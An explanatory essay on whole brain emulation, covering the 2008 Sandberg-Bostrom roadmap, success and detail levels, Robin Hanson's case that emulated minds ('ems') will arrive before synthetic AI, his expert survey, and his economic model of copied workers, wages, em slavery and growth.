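# Whole brain emulation and Robin Hanson's scenario of human minds running in software

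## What it means to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model of it that is accurate enough to behave as that brain would. The standard account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Models of worms, fish and flies exist, but Schons judges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that none is yet fully faithful to the animal's biology.

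The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulated person an em. He argued that copying brains would bring human-level machine intelligence before any other method did, and he worked out the kind of economy that would follow once employers could copy workers as software.

The idea is much older than any technology for carrying it out. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with manufactured parts, and science fiction writers later took up the theme. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the first popular description of a technical procedure, in which software takes over from a conscious patient's brain one nerve cell at a time. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis, and predicted that a full map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Hanson published his first paper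 on the economics in 1994. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute invited Hanson, Merkle and a small group of specialists in neuroscience, microscopy and computing to a two-day workshop in Oxford. The organisers kept economics and philosophy off the agenda because they thought both discussions would go better with a better understanding of the brain. The 2008 roadmap grew out of that meeting, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it a first draft.

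### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron, or nerve cell, gathers signals from other neurons through branching fibres called dendrites. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down another fibre, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, making it either more or less likely to fire. Brains learn and remember through plasticity, which is change in these connections and in the cells themselves. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains that a connectome can be written as a large grid of numbers, where the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron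 i. The grid leaves out how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes and how each cell responds electrically. One of the main disputes about emulation is how much these missing quantities matter.

### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities, the first of which is scanning. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope sharp enough to show the finest fibres, some only 50 nanometres wide. This scan destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered scanning a living brain but thought the prospects poor. Magnetic resonance imaging, the best candidate, cannot show anything smaller than about 8 micrometres in living tissue, which is more than a hundred times too coarse.

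Translation turns the pictures into a model. Software has to correct distortions, follow every fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses and sort the cells into types. It must then estimate, from appearance alone, how each cell and synapse behaves, and enter the results in a database.

Running the model takes a body as well as a computer with enough memory and speed. People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so an emulated person needs something to feel and somewhere to act. In the roadmap's design, a body simulator turns the brain model's motor signals into movements and sends sensations back, while an environment simulator supplies the surroundings. A robot could replace both. Sandberg and Bostrom expect neither simulator to delay the project, since both need only a tiny share of the computing that the brain needs. They note that some of what a person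 knows about standing and walking is stored in the spinal cord, so a brain attached to a generic cord might spend months of subjective time effectively paralysed while it relearned. Scanning the person's own cord too would avoid this, and would probably add little work because the cord has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) listed the capabilities as recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and running the model in a body. Recording was not on the 2008 list. The 2008 plan relied on inferring a neuron's behaviour from its anatomy, which its authors flagged as a main uncertainty. Recordings supply some of the numbers that anatomy does not, and researchers can check the finished model against them. But single-cell recordings in people usually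 cover a few hundred neurons, so a human emulation would still have to get almost everything from the scan, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software made for another by imitating the other machine's inner workings. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original system. A simulation, in their usage, has only some of them. They also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f, given an input I, and produces an output O by a rule g:

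x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rules F and G simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system if it also produces those outputs by the same process, meaning that F is the same as the system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

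Taken literally, the strict version would rule out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's random noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

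Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

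What counts as an emulation depends heavily on the meaning of "relevant", and the 2025 definition does not remove the difficulty. It requires the same internal causal workings "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", but doesn't specify the level. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a model qualifies as an emulation from the question of how accurately it matches the animal.

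A March 2026 claim by Eon Systems shows why the distinction is needed. The company announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Its published brain model is based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. In that paper, as Mineault describes it, every neuron had identical electrical properties, and a single constant, found by trial and error, scaled the strength of all the connections. Mineault, writing after a wave of similar demonstrations in September 2026, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The model also does not meet Schons's much higher standard for a faithful emulation, which requires several linked compartments per neuron, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals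 that adjust how the cells behave.

### Copying without understanding

Someone writing an emulator for an old games console needs to know how the console's chips respond to each instruction, but not how any of the games work. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that, similarly, a complete record of a brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from one moment to the next would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody could explain how the whole produces thought. For example, if synchronised rhythms across the brain turn out to matter for perception, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not its builders were looking for them. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

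Unlike synthetic AI, which people build by programming or training rather than by copying an individual brain, emulation would not require a theory of intelligence. It would still require a great deal of cell biology, because neurons have no manuals like those for a game console's chips. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers would need broad knowledge of the brain's low-level processes, and enough knowledge of the higher ones to decide which data to collect and to test whether the model works.

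### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success levels.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between each object in the scan and an object in the model |
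| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example to do every task in a normal human job |
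| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The first three entries are only materials for an emulation. The order is looser near the top, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about how the sixth-level criteria relate to each other and whether meeting levels 4 and 5 would also satisfy them.

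Hanson's economic claims need only 6a, role-fit emulation, because an em that could do a job would compete for wages whatever else was true of it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe his 1994 paper as a study of this kind of emulation, and they judge that nothing up to and including 6a appears to depend on strong metaphysical assumptions. At its most demanding, 6a requires an em to pass a personal version of the Turing test, in which people who knew the original cannot tell from the answers which of the two they are talking to. Many jobs could be done by an em that would fail this test.

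At level 6b, the em would also be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the em. At level 6c, the scanned person would also have survived as the em and would have had reason to care in advance what would happen to it. Neither follows from good performance. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a working emulation need not be conscious, unless one already holds that consciousness is a matter of function, and that a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the one scanned.

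### Levels of detail

To describe how finely the model must represent the brain, the roadmap adapts a scale that John Fiala proposed at the workshop. The scale's numbers do not correspond to the success levels above.

| Level of detail | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, with the wiring plan typical of the species |
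| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their firing and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism |
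| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell these complexes lie |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Spiking networks often use point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit. Electrophysiology requires compartment models, which divide a cell into linked parts with their own voltages. Further down the table, the modeller needs less insight but more computing power, because the physics of a molecule is well understood but there are a great many molecules. The data also change, from a little very complex information about mental processes to huge quantities of simple information about positions and types. Most of the workshop's participants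 expected the level of detail required to be between levels 4 and 6, inclusive.

### What has to be true

Sandberg and Bostrom state their assumptions openly, so that experiments can prove them wrong:

- Computability: a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or any part that it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: it is enough to know the parts and how they interact.
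- Scale separation: at some level of detail, one can predict behaviour without modelling the finer levels below.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people could really build can run the result.
- Brain-centredness: the model needs the brain and some of the body, not the whole body.

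Someone who thinks consciousness has an effect in the brain that no computation could reproduce is denying computability and so has a reason to doubt even 6a, but someone who doubts only that software can feel anything does not.

Whole brain emulation depends most on scale separation, which means that a system's behaviour at one level can be predicted without modelling the levels below it. Computers and lasers have this property. An engineer, for example, can predict what a program will do from its logic without tracking the currents in the chip. But nobody can forecast a turbulent flow in detail without modelling its smallest swirls, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like this. They think a cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They find it less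 likely that small columns of neurons could serve as the basic units. In one experiment they cite, stimulating a single neuron could sway an animal's decision about what it sensed. This counts against averaging over groups of cells, but it does not establish how detailed the model of each cell must be.

To find out how much detail an emulation needs, researchers can model the same piece of brain at several levels of detail and see where the results stop improving. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as open and called it strictly empirical.

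### Four views of where this leads

Hanson thinks emulations will come before synthetic AI, because copying a brain requires less understanding than designing a mind. Others expect synthetic AI to come first. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for this possibility in 2008, and noted that powerful AI would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains but might make emulation much easier.

A different objection, from biology, is that a lab could have a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram, and still be unable to make it behave like the animal it came from. This objection applies to the early stages of emulation as well as the later ones.

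The last view concerns safety. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope machines built on the brain's design would be easier to align with human values. A more specific proposal is to run emulated people faster than real time, so that they experience more than a second for each second on the clock, and have them work in a box, a closed computer system with restricted contact with the outside world. This requires more than an em that can do a job, because the case for trusting it depends on its having kept the character of a person whom others already had reason to trust. That standard is closer to level 5 than to the bare minimum for 6a.

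## Hanson's argument that brains will be copied before intelligence is programmed

Hanson first made the case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy* that drew on his nine years in AI research. He supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest design problems people ever take on. If so, computers will improve until they match the processing power of a human brain before anyone knows how to program them to think as well as a person does. Programmers catch up with their hardware slowly. In 1994 they could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was new. During such a lag, people who could not write human-level software might still manage to copy some, because every living person's brain already runs it.

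Programmers call this kind of copying "porting". In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson contrasted porting with studying what an old program does and writing a new one that does the same, which is closer to what AI researchers attempt. Porting with an emulator, as with the old games console, requires understanding the machine but not the program.

To emulate a brain, engineers would need rules for the behavior of each kind of small unit in it, whether synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Hanson expected such rules to exist because physics and biochemistry are local and finite, so a unit has a limited number of states and ways to interact. He also argued that brains keep working despite small disturbances, so a slightly wrong rule can still be good enough. He granted that the rules might be hard to find. Timothy B. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, rejected the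 idea of emulating a brain and saw no reason to think that anyone would ever make a functionally equivalent copy in software.

In 1994 Hanson only supposed that AI would be difficult. He called this his impression, added that many AI researchers disagreed, and noted that his financial advice would also suit readers who expected AI to come first. His later claims are firmer. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of getting advanced machine intelligence within a century. *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book, forecasts that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

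### Three technologies against many small steps

Hanson says emulation requires scanners, a model of each type of cell, and cheap, fast, parallel computers, which is much like the roadmap's list. In IEEE Spectrum, he expected good enough computers and scanners within a few decades and thought the cell models might take longer. Researchers had already modelled some components well after only modest effort, and he saw no reason to expect the others to be harder. This is weak evidence for a forecast, since researchers may well have begun with the easiest components. In his talk, Hanson said that the date depends on how detailed the models must be, and he estimated roughly a century in the worst case.

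An almost-complete emulation would be worth little. Hanson wrote in 1994 that brain models that got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad. But a complete emulation would have the whole range of human skills from the start. By contrast, he expects synthetic AI to develop through a long series of programs that are each useful for something, none of which transforms the field by itself.

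Hanson gave his reasons for expecting AI to progress in small steps in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a research group that studies AI forecasts. The biggest jumps in the best available locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of their total improvement. In industry and education, most of the value comes from many specialised tools, and relatively little from the most general ones. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and on his reading of the research, humans pulled ahead after modest improvements let them build up a shared culture. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, seemed to him a real jump, but one in line with others over seventy years of computing.

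Hanson also pointed to how citations are distributed across academic papers. In every field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. But because this result is the same in every field, it is a poor test of whether intelligence is an exception.

AI is more likely to arrive surprisingly early if it depends on one great discovery than if it depends on many small ones. Suppose the expected wait for AI is 200 years. If it needs one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200. If it needs thousands of small discoveries and researchers have made only half of them, the chance is close to zero.

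### Extrapolating from twenty years of AI research

To estimate the length of the wait, Hanson asked people how far they had come. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability methods in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in twenty years and keeps to the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/p years:

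20 / 0.10 = 200 years,  20 / 0.05 = 400 years

The arithmetic is right, but the total of 200 to 400 years includes 20 that had already passed. Counting the remaining 180 to 380 years from 2012 gives dates between 2192 and 2392. The post itself was vaguer, with "at least a century to go" and perhaps a great many centuries. In a later post defending his book, Hanson gave two to four centuries for the typical subfield and longer for most of them.

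Until 2017, Hanson asked the same question of experts he met at talks and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group kept updating, lists their answers. The last column below extrapolates each answer at a constant rate.

| Expert and year | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Total time implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 400 years |
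| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 years |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 2,000 years |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 100 years |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | None |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 2,000 years |
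| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 400 years |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 years |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | No particular field | 5% | Not given | 400 years |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 200 years |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 400 years |
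| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 4,000 years |

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed this among the surveys that chose participants without an objective standard, and described the participants as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask". Their answers range from a century to more than four thousand years, and the two specialists in language differ by a factor of two. Everyone who reported a steady pace of progress answered in 2012. The four who reported acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them placed it within the previous five years. Two others thought progress was slowing. The sample therefore shows no clear trend, but it gives little support for a constant rate either.

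AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to a larger sample, 107 answers that machine-learning researchers gave in 2016. Counting from 2020, their median answer implied 36 years to human-level AI, while Hanson's sample implied 372. (An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 gives exactly 372, since it implies 400 years in total, less the 20 already covered and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.) Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Just eight of the 107 researchers had that much experience, and their median was 142 years. The median was 86 years for the 38 with at least ten years' experience and 24 for the 69 with less.

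Veterans may be better judges of how much work remains. But if most of the progress is recent, an average over a long career includes the slow early years, and a forecast based on it will be too long. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said their field had sped up, which favours the second explanation.

Hanson defends his question on psychological grounds. He told AI Impacts that researchers who say human-level AI is forty or fifty years away are answering with the confidence people have about anything abstract and distant, but that they remember every obstacle when asked about problems they have worked on for twenty years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had noticed the same mismatch and suggested, among other explanations, that the small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. The 2016 results fit this suggestion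 better than Hanson's explanation. In that larger survey, the median answer to a direct question about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive was 36 years from 2020, the same date that Hanson's question gave, although AI Impacts found that other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its sentences true, and said that 7.9 per cent described something important in the video. How far the program was from human ability depends on whether its remaining faults needed thousands of separate repairs or one better method, which is the point in dispute. However, Hanson sensibly asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier,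 so that nobody could redefine it around its successes.

A straight-line extrapolation also leaves out the computing power that the progress required. If researchers had a thousand times more computing power at the end of the twenty years than at the start, sustaining the same rate of progress for another 372 years would mean multiplying it by a thousand between eighteen and nineteen more times. That is a total factor of about 10<sup>56</sup>, which no conceivable industry could supply. Either progress will slow down long before then, or human-level AI needs far less computing power than the line implies and the last part of the distance will go much faster than the first. Hanson leans towards the slowdown. He measures progress in doublings of the world economy, which take about fifteen years each, so three centuries would contain twenty. He also expected computer hardware to improve more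 slowly in the coming decades than it had in the past.

### The brain as integrated software

Even if the survey is weak evidence, Hanson has a separate reason to think programmers will not soon match the brain. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* starts with how people write software. When programmers need something new, they open a blank file. Computer memory is cheap, so they keep the new code in modules, which are parts that depend on each other as little as possible, and put limited effort into finding the best overall organisation. As they adapt the code to changing conditions, it becomes fragile, or "rots", and eventually somebody rewrites it from scratch.

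Brain tissue uses scarce space and energy, and brains do not separate software from hardware, so a new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more economical way of representing existing ones. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this pressure produced a densely connected system that reuses general abstractions throughout. Individual skills are hard to extract and use alone, but the system as a whole handles broad, tangled problems better than any program, and the inherited systems that people learn with show little sign of rot. He therefore expects programs to take over narrow, fast-changing tasks and brains to keep the work that requires a broad view.

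This account also explains why he doubts that AI designers could learn much by inspecting a scanned brain. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson compared this to working out a general financial system from dozens of decades-old financial programs, all badly tangled and available only as object code that machines can run, without the programmers' source code. Some readers of his book had objected that ems would invent synthetic AI within hours of arriving. Hanson replied that access to brain circuits would speed up the work by less than a factor of two. Adding researchers would not speed it up proportionally either, because in some measured cases progress grows only with the square root of their number.

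Hanson proposed a test of whether well-integrated authors write well-integrated code. If they do, code that programs write should be even more modular than human code, and should rot faster. He notes that programmers who change a program recompile it instead of editing the compiler's old output. This is weak support, because they would do so whenever recompiling is quick, whether or not the output rots.

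A larger gap in the argument is that Hanson contrasts brains with code that people write by hand, and gives one sentence to the "few parts" that come from statistical analysis of large datasets. A neural network trained on data does not begin as a set of tidy modules. Training adjusts a fixed number of connection strengths together, which is somewhat like the pressure Hanson thinks made brains so well integrated. Reasons handwritten programs fall short of brains may therefore not apply to trained ones.

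Hanson found the argument very persuasive. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that matching brains at what they do best would take "unrealistically large investments" for a long time, and that it would be "crazy" to expect one team to invent general AI through a few key insights. He raised his earlier estimate of the chance that his book would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent, although he reported no new evidence in the post about scanning or modelling brains.

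### What the order depends on

Hanson says his date for emulation is not central, and that ems would come first "even if ems take many centuries". His survey cannot support this on its own. If the typical subfield reaches human level within four centuries and emulation takes six, synthetic AI could easily come first. For ems to still come first, the slowest subfields would have to delay the rest, or programs would have to remain inferior to brains however long people work on them.

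Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on slow progress in synthetic AI. If human-level AI is two centuries away, emulation could arrive decades later than his estimate of one century and still come first. If human-level AI is 36 years away, emulation would come second even if it took only half the time he allows.

A programmed or trained system that could do most human mental work before anyone had emulated a brain would refute Hanson's argument. Weaker evidence against it could appear sooner. Hanson told AI Impacts that his view of intelligence could change if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. He also suggested tracking how quickly machines take over American jobs. A single method that advanced many subfields at once would be especially strong evidence against his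 argument, because his extrapolation treats each subfield as moving at its own pace. After the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E appeared, Hanson still thought emulation was more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first, but only "a bit more likely".

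## Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes cheap emulations (ems) and works out what kind of economy would follow. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody yet understands brains well enough to reorganise an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. He applies standard results from economics and other sciences wherever he can. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he described an em as a black box. An employer can copy it, change its speed or switch it off, but cannot extract a single skill from it or merge two copies whose experiences have diverged.

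### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

In 1994 Hanson explained how copying would lower wages, using the example of a contract lawyer who has become an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without a job or savings, so she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living on what it could earn. She can even agree to a copy that begins in debt, since it could repay the price of its hardware out of its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until pay has fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Most ems might refuse these terms, but a few willing ones would be enough to lower the wage for everybody.

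Some invented numbers show where the copying stops. Suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, an em lawyer does the same work, and an em's hardware, power and cooling cost $10,000 a year. Each extra lawyer is worth less than the last, because clients pay for the most valuable contracts first. If the value of an extra lawyer halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, then with n lawyers it is:

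w(n) = $100,000 × √(1,000 / n)

| Number of lawyers | Yearly value of one more | Value minus the cost of running an em | Total yearly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $200 million |
| 25,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

Copying is profitable until there are 100,000 lawyers, each earning exactly what it costs to run an em. Once there are more than 6,250 lawyers, the wage is too low for a human lawyer who needs $40,000 a year to live, and that lawyer has to find another income. Total wages still rise tenfold, so Hanson can predict both poor workers and a rich economy.

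The fall in wages depends on competition as well as copying. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. If a single clan supplied every lawyer and decided jointly how many to make, it would do best to stop at 25,000 and charge $20,000 for each. Hanson noted in 1994 that families of copies might control prices this way. In the book, he therefore says how far wages fall depends on the number of rivals. Once employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

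Hanson expects ems on a subsistence wage to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day but to escape hunger, sickness and grime, because they would live mostly in virtual reality, where comfort is cheap. Few people who would make productive ems would accept such wages now. But lenders and employers would copy the capable few who did, and copies would share their originals' values far more reliably than children share their parents'. Hanson expects some comforts to survive this selection, because some leisure improves work enough to make up for the time lost.

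### If governments restrict copying or somebody owns the copies

In the example, a law capping the number of lawyers at 4,000 would hold the wage at $50,000, but anyone who ran an illegal copy would gain $40,000 a year from each one. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

Someone who owns an em and pays only for its hardware keeps the difference between what the em produces and what it costs to run. That difference falls from $90,000 a year while lawyers are scarce to nothing once there are 100,000 of them. Hanson concludes that em slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit from it. His own figures allow for more profit than this suggests. If wages settled at four times the cost of hardware, a slave owner could keep up to three quarters of what an em produced, less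 the cost of training and managing it.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks ems would be slaves from the start. *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, records his view that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and the humans in control would decide which brains to copy and how to treat the copies. In Econlib (2016), Caplan added that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what they can do, which copying removes. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with pain for doing worse. Caplan wrote in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that owners would also choose docile people to scan, because they would then not have to spend anything on frightening workers into obedience.

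In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour. Employers who want care, initiative or persuasion mostly rely on other motives, and he thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan's counterexample was the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists. Hanson also noted that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect good treatment or die against their will. This gives early volunteers some bargaining power but does little for copies stolen later. In 1994 Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an em might torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

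Hanson's historical evidence is that most people have not been slaves, even where competition was strong. Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some statements in Hanson's summary of the research on slavery were wrong. Historical averages may not matter much here anyway, because an em's owner, unlike any past employer of slaves or free workers, could run the same em once under threat and once on good terms, then keep whichever arrangement produced more.

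Caplan claimed that if owners copied docile people and enslaved them, at least 90 per cent of the details in the book would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan reported that 80 per cent was wrong, while Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same list. About half of Hanson's figure came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be literally robot-like, with no preferences or disagreements of their own. Who is right about this matters for the book's chapters on love, religion and politics, but not for the predicted fall in wages.

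### How fast the economy could grow

Factories can make machines quickly, but nobody can make workers quickly, and extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. In a standard textbook model, output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = K<sup>0.3</sup> × L<sup>0.7</sup>

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. If factories can produce labour, the economy can keep doubling about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves and the computers that ems run on. Hanson says the ems' speed should not add much to growth, and a faster em does need proportionally more hardware.

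The first of Hanson's two estimates of the doubling time comes from manufacturing. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes the book's figure that today's machine shops and factories take about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. Hanson thinks innovation could shorten this time. The estimate covers machines that make machines, but not how quickly the mines, power plants and building sites that supply them could expand.

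The second estimate comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of total world output going back two million years. Three periods of steady exponential growth matched the estimates with an average error of 1.7 per cent. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

| Period of growth | Doubling time | Speed relative to the period before |
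|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another jump is of similar size, dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each number in the last column gives a possible new doubling time. Hanson got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. At one doubling a month, the slower pace he often mentions, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

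Three ratios are very little evidence, and one of them compares brain size with economic output, which Hanson acknowledges are not directly comparable. The other two rest on poor data. Hanson used only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. For the millennia after that, he used population figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had taken them from Michael Kremer. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

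The world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years, either. In 1998 it was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson's model treated as part of a slow transition to the faster rate, with 2020 as the halfway point. Growth has not accelerated since. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling of world output that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that more than 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell well short of the long-term trend. Starting from 15 years instead of 6.3 would put the next doubling time at three to five weeks. In a 2016 interview that Fox Business published, Hanson described the past jumps more loosely as fifty-fold or greater, and a fifty-fold jump from 15 years would give a doubling time of almost four months.

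The choice of curve makes a larger difference. A simple sum of four exponentials fitted the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, and gave next doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Other readings of the record have no distinct eras. In *Hyperbolic growth*, doubling times shorten fairly smoothly from 1,000 years to 15 before the recent slowdown. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a single modern speed-up fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration, which would leave no pattern to extend. Hanson himself wrote only, in the abstract of a later version, that the history "weakly suggests" a new period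 with a doubling time of days.

Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation, scarce resources and a shortage of good locations to prevent it. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he wrote that the world economy will never double even in a year. Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He thinks some government would have a strong reason to remove its obstacles, because the first city or nation to do so could soon dominate the rest.

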